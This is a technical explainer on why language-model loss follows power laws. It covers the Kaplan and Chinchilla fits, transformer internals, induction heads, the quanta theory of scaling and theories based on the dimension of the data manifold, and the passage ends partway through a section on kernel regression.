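# Where neural scaling laws come from, and what does the computing inside a network

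## Scaling laws and the parts of a language model

A neural scaling law is a regular relation between a neural network's average error and its number of parameters (adjustable values), the amount of training data, or the length of training. The best-studied cases are large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Bigger models trained on more text make smaller errors, and the improvement follows a simple curve closely enough that developers use small, cheap training runs to plan large, expensive ones. Nobody designed the models to follow this curve, and researchers disagree about why they do. A separate field, mechanistic interpretability, examines the insides of trained networks to find out what they compute. The two fields are connected because explaining why bigger networks do better requires some account of what those networks contain.

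### Loss, power laws and exponents

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a large body of text and expressed in nats. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if the probability was one in a hundred. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because the earlier words in a text don't fully determine the next one.

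In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, a relation of the form $y = Cx^{-a}$, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The scaling exponent $a$ determines how fast the loss falls as a resource grows. They estimated it at about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, in each case when the other resource was plentiful. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, and halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

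Those figures are now history, partly because a pure power law heads towards zero and the loss cannot. The formula that replaced it has a floor:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted this formula to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their conclusions. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which they estimated at 1.69 nats. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training data. Together they make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or data could remove. The fitted values were $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

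Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its size term is about 0.08 nats, its data term about 0.16, and its total loss about 1.94. To halve the size term, $N^{0.34}$ has to double, which means multiplying $N$ by $2^{1/0.34}$, or about 7.7. The new model would need about 540 billion parameters, and its total loss would be only about 2% lower. Halving the data term would take about 12 times as many tokens.

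The 2020 exponent of 0.076 describes the whole loss, while the 0.34 here describes only the part that depends on size, which shrinks much faster than the total. The value of 0.34 is not settled, either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to a partial reconstruction of the original data. The formula is still the standard one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original training runs well, but that its forecasts get worse as the gap in computing power grows between the small runs used for fitting and the large runs to be predicted.

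A 2% change in the average loss also shows little about what changed in the model's predictions. The loss averages over thousands of different kinds of prediction, so a model could learn arithmetic while the loss curve barely changes.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer converts each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step at layer $l$ as

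$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h$ is the running vector at one position in the text, $a$ is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and $f$ is the contribution of its feed-forward part. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and the number of dimensions in it is the network's width. One run from the input to the prediction of the next token is a forward pass.

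Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a vector computed from the current token with vectors computed from the tokens so far, turns how well they match into weights, and adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the stream. A head that gives nearly all its weight to one earlier token in effect copies information from that token to the current position.

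The feed-forward layers, or multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), work on one position at a time. A first matrix turns the stream into a longer list of numbers, called neurons. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each neuron separately, and a second matrix turns the result back into a vector of the stream's width. The output layer, or unembedding, follows the last layer and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final step converts the logits into probabilities.

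Everything enters the stream by addition, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel. A feed-forward layer much higher in the network can still use what a head added in layer 2, unless something in between has cancelled it. Researchers say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream.

According to Kaplan and colleagues, a transformer of the standard shape has about $12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$ parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens to vectors. The feed-forward layers hold two thirds of these parameters and attention holds the rest. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the size, while doubling the number of layers only doubles it. At a given size, the balance between width and depth hardly affects the loss. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a network with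 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This flexibility is convenient for engineers, but it is little help in inferring from the architecture what the extra parameters are doing.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what the transformer arithmetic described above achieves. Its first difficulty is deciding which units to divide the network into. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units. Many individual neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things.

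Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (the values it computes internally during a forward pass). When the input is "dog", for instance, a model may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" in the same vector.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. For example, if three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, then each time one is active at full strength, a reading along either of the other two is off by half a unit. This kind of error is called interference, and a network can tolerate it if few features are active at once.

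Overlapping directions are hard to interpret, and the usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the original vector accurately while using as few dictionary entries as possible. Early versions worked on small models such as GPT-2 Small. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from that year, and found millions of features, including some related to deception and to flattery of the user. The features found depend partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

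A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour, such as completing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers find circuits by interfering with the network and seeing how its output changes.

The bluntest method is ablation, which removes or neutralises a component to see what the network loses. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives an example from a small transformer that had learned to pick the correct label from examples in its input. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the trained network barely depended on that connection. A known weakness of ablation is that setting a component to zero, or even to its average value, may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. The damage may then come from the unfamiliar state rather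 than from the loss of the component. For example, if a component's normal values lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, which is not a normal value.

Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another, which avoids the use of arbitrary values. Rai and colleagues use the prompts "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". A researcher runs both, then repeats the Italian run with one component's activation taken from the French run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information that matters to the answer. Researchers patch in this direction to look for components that suffice to restore a behaviour, and patch Italian values into the French run to look for components that the behaviour needs. The two tests can identify different parts of the network.

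Faithfulness measures how well a proposed circuit explains a network's behaviour, as the share of that behaviour the circuit reproduces. Suppose the full network scores the right answer 4 logits above the wrong one, and the gap is 3 logits when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The circuit's faithfulness by this measure is 75%.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models completes repeated sequences. For example, if a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the circuit raises the probability of "urs" after any later "D".

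Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "urs" records that "D" came before it. At the second "D", the later head, called the induction head, attends to the position with the matching record and increases the logit of "urs". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens.

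Induction heads form abruptly. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training and found that, in models with more than one layer, the heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Their advantage in predicting the 500th token of a passage over the 50th rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there. The change was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, as one would expect if an induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the same abrupt improvement.

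Ablation showed that induction heads account for almost all of this use of context in small models without feed-forward layers. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and later work attributes learning tasks from a few examples to a different kind of head. More recent experiments have strengthened the link between induction heads and the loss in small networks. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a minimal transformer to 19 quantities and found that three of them, which together make an induction head, drove the drop in loss.

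Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens a model needs to form induction heads is proportional to B^0.63 × L^0.38, where B is the batch size (the number of sequences the model processes per update) and L is the length of those sequences. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

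Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models of 13 million and 13 billion parameters, with about the same gain from context in both, so the larger model's advantage comes from something else. One-layer networks are the exception, because they lack induction heads. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a lump in their curve of loss against computing power where one-layer networks give way to two-layer ones, and they left the one-layer networks out of the fit. The lack of induction heads is a plausible cause of the lump.

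### Two linked questions

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason loss follows a power law as unclear. Existing mathematics does not readily explain it. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory for two-layer networks suggests an exponent of one half for model size, well above the 0.34 they measured.

Researchers have found both compact algorithms and heuristics in trained models, and they disagree about which makes up most of a network's computation. An induction head is close to a compact algorithm, a short procedure that gives the right answer across a whole class of inputs. A heuristic is useful only in a narrow context, like a rule that raises the probability of "Francisco" after "San".

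The questions are linked because each theory of scaling assumes something about what a larger network contains that a smaller one lacks. In one theory, the larger network has additional, rarer skills, so comparing the two should reveal new circuits. In another, it approximates the same underlying function at a finer resolution, so the comparison should show finer distinctions. In a third, its wider residual stream lets it represent features with less overlap, which should produce cleaner signals. The induction head fits most naturally with the first theory because it forms suddenly and visibly changes the loss curve. If a network acquires a great many such pieces at different times, most with effects too small to see on the curve, the total loss could fall smoothly even though each piece forms suddenly.

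## The view that scaling adds discrete skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns the idea that many small, sudden gains add up to a smooth loss curve into a theory that yields the scaling exponents. In this theory, a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, such as a single fact or a procedure for adding numbers, and has either learned each one or not. The paper calls these pieces quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. A larger network has the same quanta as a smaller one, plus extra ones that help predict fewer tokens. The mathematics resembles that of a simpler model from 2021, in which the learner only memorises.

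### Hutter's memorising learner

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest model whose error falls as a power law in the amount of data. In standard statistics, the error of a model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data typically falls as $n^{-1/2}$ or $n^{-1}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, but large neural networks improve more slowly. Hutter conjectured that this slower improvement requires data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn.

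His learner receives a stream of items, for example words, each of which has a fixed label. It stores every item and label in a table. When it has to label a new example, it makes an error only if the item isn't in the table yet. If item $i$ turns up with probability $\theta_i$, the expected error after $n$ examples is

$$E_n = \sum_i \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n$$

where $(1-\theta_i)^n$ is the chance that item $i$ has not appeared so far and $\theta_i$ is the chance that it appears next.

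How fast this sum shrinks depends on how unequal the frequencies are. Suppose they follow a power law, $\theta_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the item's rank. After $n$ examples the learner has probably seen every item with a frequency above about $1/n$, or roughly the first $n^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ items. The items beyond rank $i$ have a combined probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so the error is proportional to $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. The error falls as $n^{-0.5}$ when $\alpha = 1$ and as about $n^{-0.09}$ when $\alpha = 0.1$. Hutter's simulations agreed closely with both exponents.

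Other distributions give different curves. If ten items are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies themselves fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as $1/n$, which is faster than most experiments have found. In this model, a slow power law requires a long tail of rare items, which text has. In the first 20,469 words of a book, Hutter found that frequency was very close to inversely proportional to rank, and that more than half of the words appeared only once. The learning curve for labelling these words was roughly a power law, although it bent downwards at large $n$ because the vocabulary is finite.

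Hutter described the model as "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". Its lookup table never generalises, so seeing "cat" a thousand times doesn't help with "cats". The table also has unlimited room, so the model can't explain why bigger networks do better.

### From use frequencies to scaling exponents

Michaud and colleagues replaced the table entries with skills. They assumed that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the quanta's use frequencies follow a power law. A quantum's use frequency is the share of tokens on which it improves the prediction. For the $k$-th most used quantum,

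$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}$$

where $\zeta(1+\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to one.

To get a loss from this, they assumed that each token depends on a single quantum. The average loss on a quantum's tokens is $b$ before the network has learned it and $a$ afterwards. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

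The second step replaces the sum of $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ beyond $n$ with an integral, which equals $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. Collecting the constants gives $L = L_\infty + Cn^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty = a$ is the loss of a network that has learned everything. If $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of quanta removes about 24% of the reducible loss.

The assumption that $a$ and $b$ are the same for all quanta can be relaxed somewhat. Suppose that a network without the relevant quantum can only guess tokens according to their overall frequency. It then does worse on rarer tokens, so $b$ rises with $k$. This adds a logarithmic term, but the curve stays close to a power law.

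If each quantum takes up $c$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for $n = N/c$ quanta, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

For data scaling, suppose the network learns a quantum only after seeing $\tau$ examples that use it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ uses of quantum $k$. The last quantum the network can learn, $n$, satisfies $Dp_n = \tau$, so $n$ is proportional to $(D/\tau)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ and the reducible loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. This is Hutter's exponent, and his learner is the special case in which one example is enough. Requiring many examples also makes the curve less noisy, since learning no longer depends on whether a single rare item appears in the training set.

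Training time gives the same exponent as data if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$.

The single number $\alpha$ therefore fixes the exponents for size, data and time, and the data exponent must be smaller than the size exponent. If the size exponent is 0.34, the data exponent should be about 0.25. Michaud and colleagues compared this relation with published exponents and judged them too messy to confirm or refute it.

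The theory also suggests forecasting capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text. Such forecasts are limited by the model's simplifying assumption that parameters and data each cap the number of quanta independently. Real networks can trade one for the other, because larger networks learn more from the same data.

### A task with the required structure

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task they built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks applies. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the last 100 bits, which the network has to learn from examples. The correct answer is whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd or even. The subtask frequencies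 follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped steeply, at a different time for each. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law in network size, data and training time. Bigger networks, and networks trained on more data, solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

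The subtasks share one layer of neurons, so it isn't obvious why the network learns them separately. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) attributes the separation to learning that happens in stages. Parameters that help with a frequent skill change much faster than those that help with a rare one, so the network nearly finishes learning the frequent skill before it makes much progress on the rare one. The explanation is partly speculative, because the equations describe a simplified model in which the skills are separate from the start.

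The sharp drops, however, are partly due to the task. Knowing two of the three relevant bits gives no information about whether the total is odd, so a network that has found only two can't do better than chance. In predicting text, partial knowledge usually helps. The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth scaling law, which is what Michaud and colleagues claimed for it, but it isn't evidence that language has this structure.

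Even here, the exponents didn't match the theory well. For training time, the theory predicted 0.29 and the measured value was 0.45. One reason is that the number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$, not $p_k^{-1}$, so rare subtasks took less time than expected. Putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the predicted exponent to about 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. Some of the rest probably arises because the derivation assumes infinitely many subtasks. There were only 500, and the loss falls faster as they run out.

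The size exponent was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large. The data exponent was too high for small $\alpha$, although the number of subtasks learned grew with data roughly as predicted. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the data exponent was too high because they took the loss at its lowest point during training, before the network had learned every subtask it could.

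### Looking for quanta in language models

To test whether text has the required structure, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters outside the token tables, did not follow the curve well, and they left it out of the fit.

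Losses on the parity task form two groups, because each subtask is either solved or unsolved, but Pythia's losses on individual tokens did not. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and more so in larger models, but they added little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats.

As model size increased, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues, borrowing terms from genetics, called a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. By this reading most tokens are polygenic, which contradicts the simplifying assumption, used to derive the power law, that each token depends on one quantum.

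They also tried to find the quanta by clustering gradients. The gradient for a token lists how much the loss on that token would change with a small change to each parameter. If a network uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and to 10,000 tokens. They chose tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a probability above about 90%. They left out tokens that the model could have predicted by copying a repeated phrase, because these were very common and clustered poorly.

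With the number of clusters set to 400, many clusters made sense. One contained continuations of number sequences, where the correct tokens differed but the rule was the same. Another contained line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, which a model can predict only if it keeps some track of line length. Most clusters centered on a single token, usually with a common reason for predicting it. Clusters from a second model, trained on simple children's stories, included "time" after "Once upon a", the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day", and nouns that had already appeared in the story. Some clusters had no evident theme.

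Coherent clusters are reasonable evidence that a model predicts different tokens in different ways, but not that its skills are discrete, because clustering divides data into groups even when the underlying differences are gradual.

The theory also predicts how quickly cluster size should fall with rank. A size exponent of 0.083 implies that use frequencies fall with rank as $k^{-1.083}$, so a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible, but the test is very weak. The slope depends on how many clusters the researcher asks for, and some of the curves were not clean power laws. On the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, the method returned about −1.1, an error nearly twice the gap between the predicted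 and measured slopes for language.

The cluster sizes may reflect only how common the tokens are, which would be a simpler explanation for a slope near −1 and would show nothing about skills. Word frequencies in ordinary text fall roughly as the inverse of rank, as they did in Hutter's book, and most of the clusters were about a single token.

### Are the sudden improvements real?

The theory was partly a response to reports of emergent abilities, abilities that small models lack and larger ones appear to gain suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness is an artefact of the metric. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores about 3%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores about 59%. On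 a graph of these scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy on each token has risen steadily.

This argument doesn't account for the abrupt drops in the Pythia curves, because those curves show the loss on single tokens, which isn't scored as pass or fail. But it does undermine the use of benchmark jumps as evidence for quanta. Models also usually improve gradually, including on most of the Pythia tokens, which is another problem for the theory.

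Michaud and colleagues reply that improvement should be gradual on polygenic tokens. If a prediction depends on twenty quanta and networks acquire each one at a different size, the loss falls in twenty small steps. Performance on a benchmark task would improve steadily if the quanta it needs are used with widely different frequencies, and suddenly if it needs only one quantum or if the frequencies are similar.

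The reply is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test. Any smooth curve can be redescribed as a sum of many small steps, so gradual curves don't count against quanta, even though abrupt curves count in their favour. Michaud and colleagues conceded that discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

The abrupt curves also need checking because they could be noise. With one training run at each size, a model may do unusually well on a particular token because of its random starting values. Michaud and colleagues proposed training several models of each size from different random seeds to see whether the average loss on the token still drops sharply as model size increases.

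If each run learns the skill suddenly but at a slightly different model size, the average over runs will be smooth, so the average alone could mislead. The spread of runs at a single size, such as that of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, is more informative. If the skill is discrete, the runs should split into one group with a high loss on the token and another with a low loss. A single cluster of intermediate values would suggest gradual learning.

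In a January 2026 essay, Michaud moved to a more modest position, which he called a "weak quanta hypothesis".

Giving up sudden learning would not cost the theory its power law. Suppose that the excess loss on the tokens of quantum $k$ shrinks gradually as the network grows, following some function $f(N/ck)$ that falls from one towards zero. The reducible loss is then proportional to

$$\sum_k k^{-(1+\alpha)} f\!\left(\frac{N}{ck}\right) \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

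for large networks, as long as $f$ falls faster than a power law with exponent $\alpha$. The original theory is the case where $f$ is a sudden step. A gentle slope gives the same exponent, so the overall scaling curve can't reveal whether the skills beneath it are discrete. The long tail of use frequencies does most of the explanatory work, and the evidence for that tail in language models is the weak result from the cluster sizes.

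### Skills that depend on one another

The 2023 theory treats quanta as independent and assumes that the order in which a network learns them depends only on how often they are used. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a hierarchy might be more realistic, since some skills require others, as long division requires subtraction.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) arranges skills in levels and defines learning so that a network acquires a skill only when it has all the prerequisites from the level below and has learned at least one concept associated with the skill. Prerequisites can make an ability appear suddenly even if the network's stock of simpler skills grows steadily. If a skill has five independent prerequisites and the network has a 50% chance of having each, it has all five about 3% of the time. At 90% each, it has all five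 about 59% of the time. The example of the five-token answer gave the same figures, but there the jump came from the scoring, while here the network lacks the ability until it has the last prerequisite. We therefore can't tell from a steep benchmark curve alone which of the two produced it.

Dependence also changes which data a network needs. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), a later paper by Michaud and others, examines whether a network trained from scratch can learn just one narrow skill. In experiments on a synthetic task with hierarchical skills, networks sometimes needed a wider range of data to learn the narrow skill. The broad data contained the simpler skills that the narrow one depended on, and so acted as a curriculum. If quanta were independent, restricting the data to the narrow skill should instead speed up learning, since every example would be relevant. When skills depend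 on each other in this way, how often a skill is used is a poor guide to when a network will learn it.

The same paper found that a trained network's skills often can't be matched perfectly to particular components that could be kept or removed. This is evidence against quanta being self-contained modules, although a skill can have discrete effects even if the computation behind it is spread across the network.

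The learning curve for hierarchical data depends on what the network has to predict. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with the Random Hierarchy Model, in which layers of rules expand each symbol into several lower-level ones, as a grammar expands a sentence into phrases and words. When the task is to classify whole examples, the error follows an S-shaped curve that drops steeply at about $vm^L$ training examples, where $v$ is the number of symbols, $m$ is the number of rules per symbol and $L$ is the number of levels. With $m = 4$, each additional level quadruples the data needed. If the rule frequencies follow a power law, the error does too. In next-token prediction, the hierarchy can produce a power law even when all the rules are equally common, and the rule frequencies do not set the exponent.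 A power law in a language model's loss therefore doesn't have to come from a power law in how often skills are used.

Skills can also compete during training, even when none is a prerequisite for another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one appearing ten times as often as the other. The 2023 theory implies that the rare task should take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

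They trace it to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill always produces small updates. Their explanation is clearest for SignGD, a simpler rule that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Until the network learns the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the signs. After that, the common skill's gradient almost vanishes and the network learns the rare skill with full-sized steps. Adam, the optimizer used in the parity experiments, behaves somewhere between the two.

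If a network learns skills one at a time and each takes the same time to learn, $n$ skills take a time proportional to $n$ rather than $n^{1+\alpha}$. The exponent for training time then rises from $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ to $\alpha$, the same as the exponent for size. Liu and colleagues repeated the multitask parity experiment with several settings of Adam, and the settings that performed best tended to give exponents between the two predictions. A scaling exponent therefore depends partly on the training method, as well as on how often the network's skills are useful.

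Liu and colleagues also simulated a network with too few parameters for its skills. Each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of parameters, and the network's level at the skill is the distance it has moved in that direction. With more skills than parameters, the directions overlap, so progress on one skill can help or harm another, and the network ends up performing worse than random guessing on some skills. When the use frequencies were proportional to $1/k$ ($\alpha = 0$), the 2023 theory predicted a size exponent of zero, but the simulated loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34, the value Hoffmann and colleagues had measured for language models. The match may be a coincidence, since it comes from a simulation of 1,000 abstract skills and requires one particular choice of frequencies. But the simulation shows that counting the skills a network has learned isn't enough to predict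 its loss when those skills have to share parameters.

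## The view that the shape of the data sets the exponent

A power law can arise without a list of separate skills. In an older explanation, a larger network computes the same function as a smaller one, but more accurately, and the exponent depends on how many independent ways the data can vary. Related theories attribute the exponent to how quickly the patterns in the data weaken from the most to the least prominent, or to how quickly the statistical link between two words weakens with the distance between them. Each theory is an attempt to derive the exponent from a measurable property of the data.

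### Dividing a surface into smaller pieces

Data with many numbers per example often vary in only a few ways. A photograph of a vase on a turntable may have a million pixels, but if only the angle of the vase and the brightness of the lamp change, two numbers are enough to identify each picture. The possible pictures then form a two-dimensional surface inside a million-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a surface, of any dimension, a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension $d$ is the number of independent directions in it.

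*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that a trained network maps its inputs to a manifold that keeps only the variation that matters for the task, then approximates a smooth function on that manifold. With more parameters, the network can divide the manifold into smaller pieces and fit each one separately.

To see what exponent this gives, take a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and cut it into small cubes of side $s$. There are $s^{-d}$ of them, and if the network spends a fixed number of parameters on each, its size $N$ is proportional to $s^{-d}$. Suppose it fits a linear function inside each small cube. The fit captures the slope of the true function and misses its curvature, so the error is proportional to $s^2$ and the squared error to $s^4$. Since $s$ is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$,

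$$\text{reducible loss} \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}$$

The argument uses linear pieces because many networks have a nonlinearity called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and these networks compute functions made of linear pieces. Cross-entropy leads to the same exponent as squared error because the excess cross-entropy is proportional to the square of the error when the predicted probabilities are close to the correct ones.

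If $d = 8$, for example, the exponent is 0.5. Halving the side of every cube takes $2^8 = 256$ times as many parameters and divides the loss by 16. If $d = 40$, the exponent is 0.1, and the same improvement takes about a trillion times as many parameters.

The theory also explains why the power law holds over such a wide range of sizes. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for language models corresponds to $d \approx 53$. In 53 dimensions, making the network 100,000 times larger shrinks the sides of the pieces by only about 20%. So small a change in resolution is unlikely to alter the shape of the curve. Different architectures should also have similar exponents if they map the data to manifolds of similar dimension.

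The same reasoning applies to training data. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) consider a network large enough to fit all its $D$ training examples exactly. The typical distance from a new input to the nearest training example is proportional to $D^{-1/d}$, so with a good fit the loss again falls with an exponent of about $4/d$. The exponents for size and data should therefore be equal, whereas in the quantization model the data exponent must be smaller.

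These exponents apply only when one resource limits the network and the other is plentiful. If a small network trains on far more data than it can use, further data only reduces sampling noise, and the gap between the loss and the small network's limit shrinks as $1/D$. Bahri and colleagues observed this exponent of 1 in several architectures, and found the same exponent when they widened networks that already had far more parameters than examples. Neither exponent depends on the dataset, unlike the much smaller exponents of language models, which belong to the regime where a single resource is the limit.

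### Measuring the dimension

The theory would be circular without a separate measurement of $d$, since any exponent implies some dimension. Sharma and Kaplan estimated $d$ from the activations in a network's last hidden layer by comparing each activation vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The higher the dimension, the closer the ratio of these distances tends to be to 1.

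The first tests used artificial data with a controllable dimension. A randomly initialised "teacher" network computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The measured dimension of the students' activations was close to $4/a$, where $a$ is the scaling exponent. This dimension rose by only about 10% over the range of student sizes. Changing the loss from squared error to other powers of the error changed the exponent as predicted.

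The relation failed in one of these experiments, where Sharma and Kaplan added the outputs of two teachers, each a function of its own three inputs. The students' activations had a dimension of about six, but the loss fell as if the dimension were three. A network can evidently learn the two functions separately and add the results. The general prediction is therefore $a \ge 4/d$, and the exponent can be much larger than $4/d$ when a task splits into independent parts.

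The results on real data are less convincing. For small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs, $4/a$ matched the measured dimension well. On three other image datasets, the power laws themselves were less clear. Bahri and colleagues studied the exponent for dataset size and also found the relation unclear for standard image datasets, although it held for artificial ones.

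Bahri and colleagues found that changes to the inputs affect the exponent more than changes to the task. Merging the 100 categories of another image collection, CIFAR-100, into fewer, broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. They suggest that the networks mostly learn the structure of the images, whatever the labels. These results support the idea that the data determine the exponent, but they don't show that dimension is the relevant property.

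For language, Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension of GPT-2 Small's activations at the last token of 10,000 texts. It was above 90, while the exponent implied 53. They call this consistent with the inequality "but quite far from equality". The true dimension may be higher, because the method is reliable only up to about 20 and usually underestimates higher dimensions. Measured over the tokens of a single passage, the dimension was about 7, so one number may not describe the manifold.

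Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 is the fairer comparison, because the derivation concerns the reducible loss. It implies a dimension of about 12, which makes the gap wider. The inequality still holds, but a lower bound of $4/90$, or about 0.04, on the exponent rules out very little.

### Patterns in order of their eigenvalues

A related theory makes more exact predictions by studying a simpler learner, kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new input from the values at the training inputs, giving more weight to similar ones. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. Every kernel has a set of characteristic patterns, its eigenfunctions, and each pattern has an eigenvalue that determines how readily the learner fits it. Slowly varying patterns typically have larger eigenvalues than rapidly varying ones.

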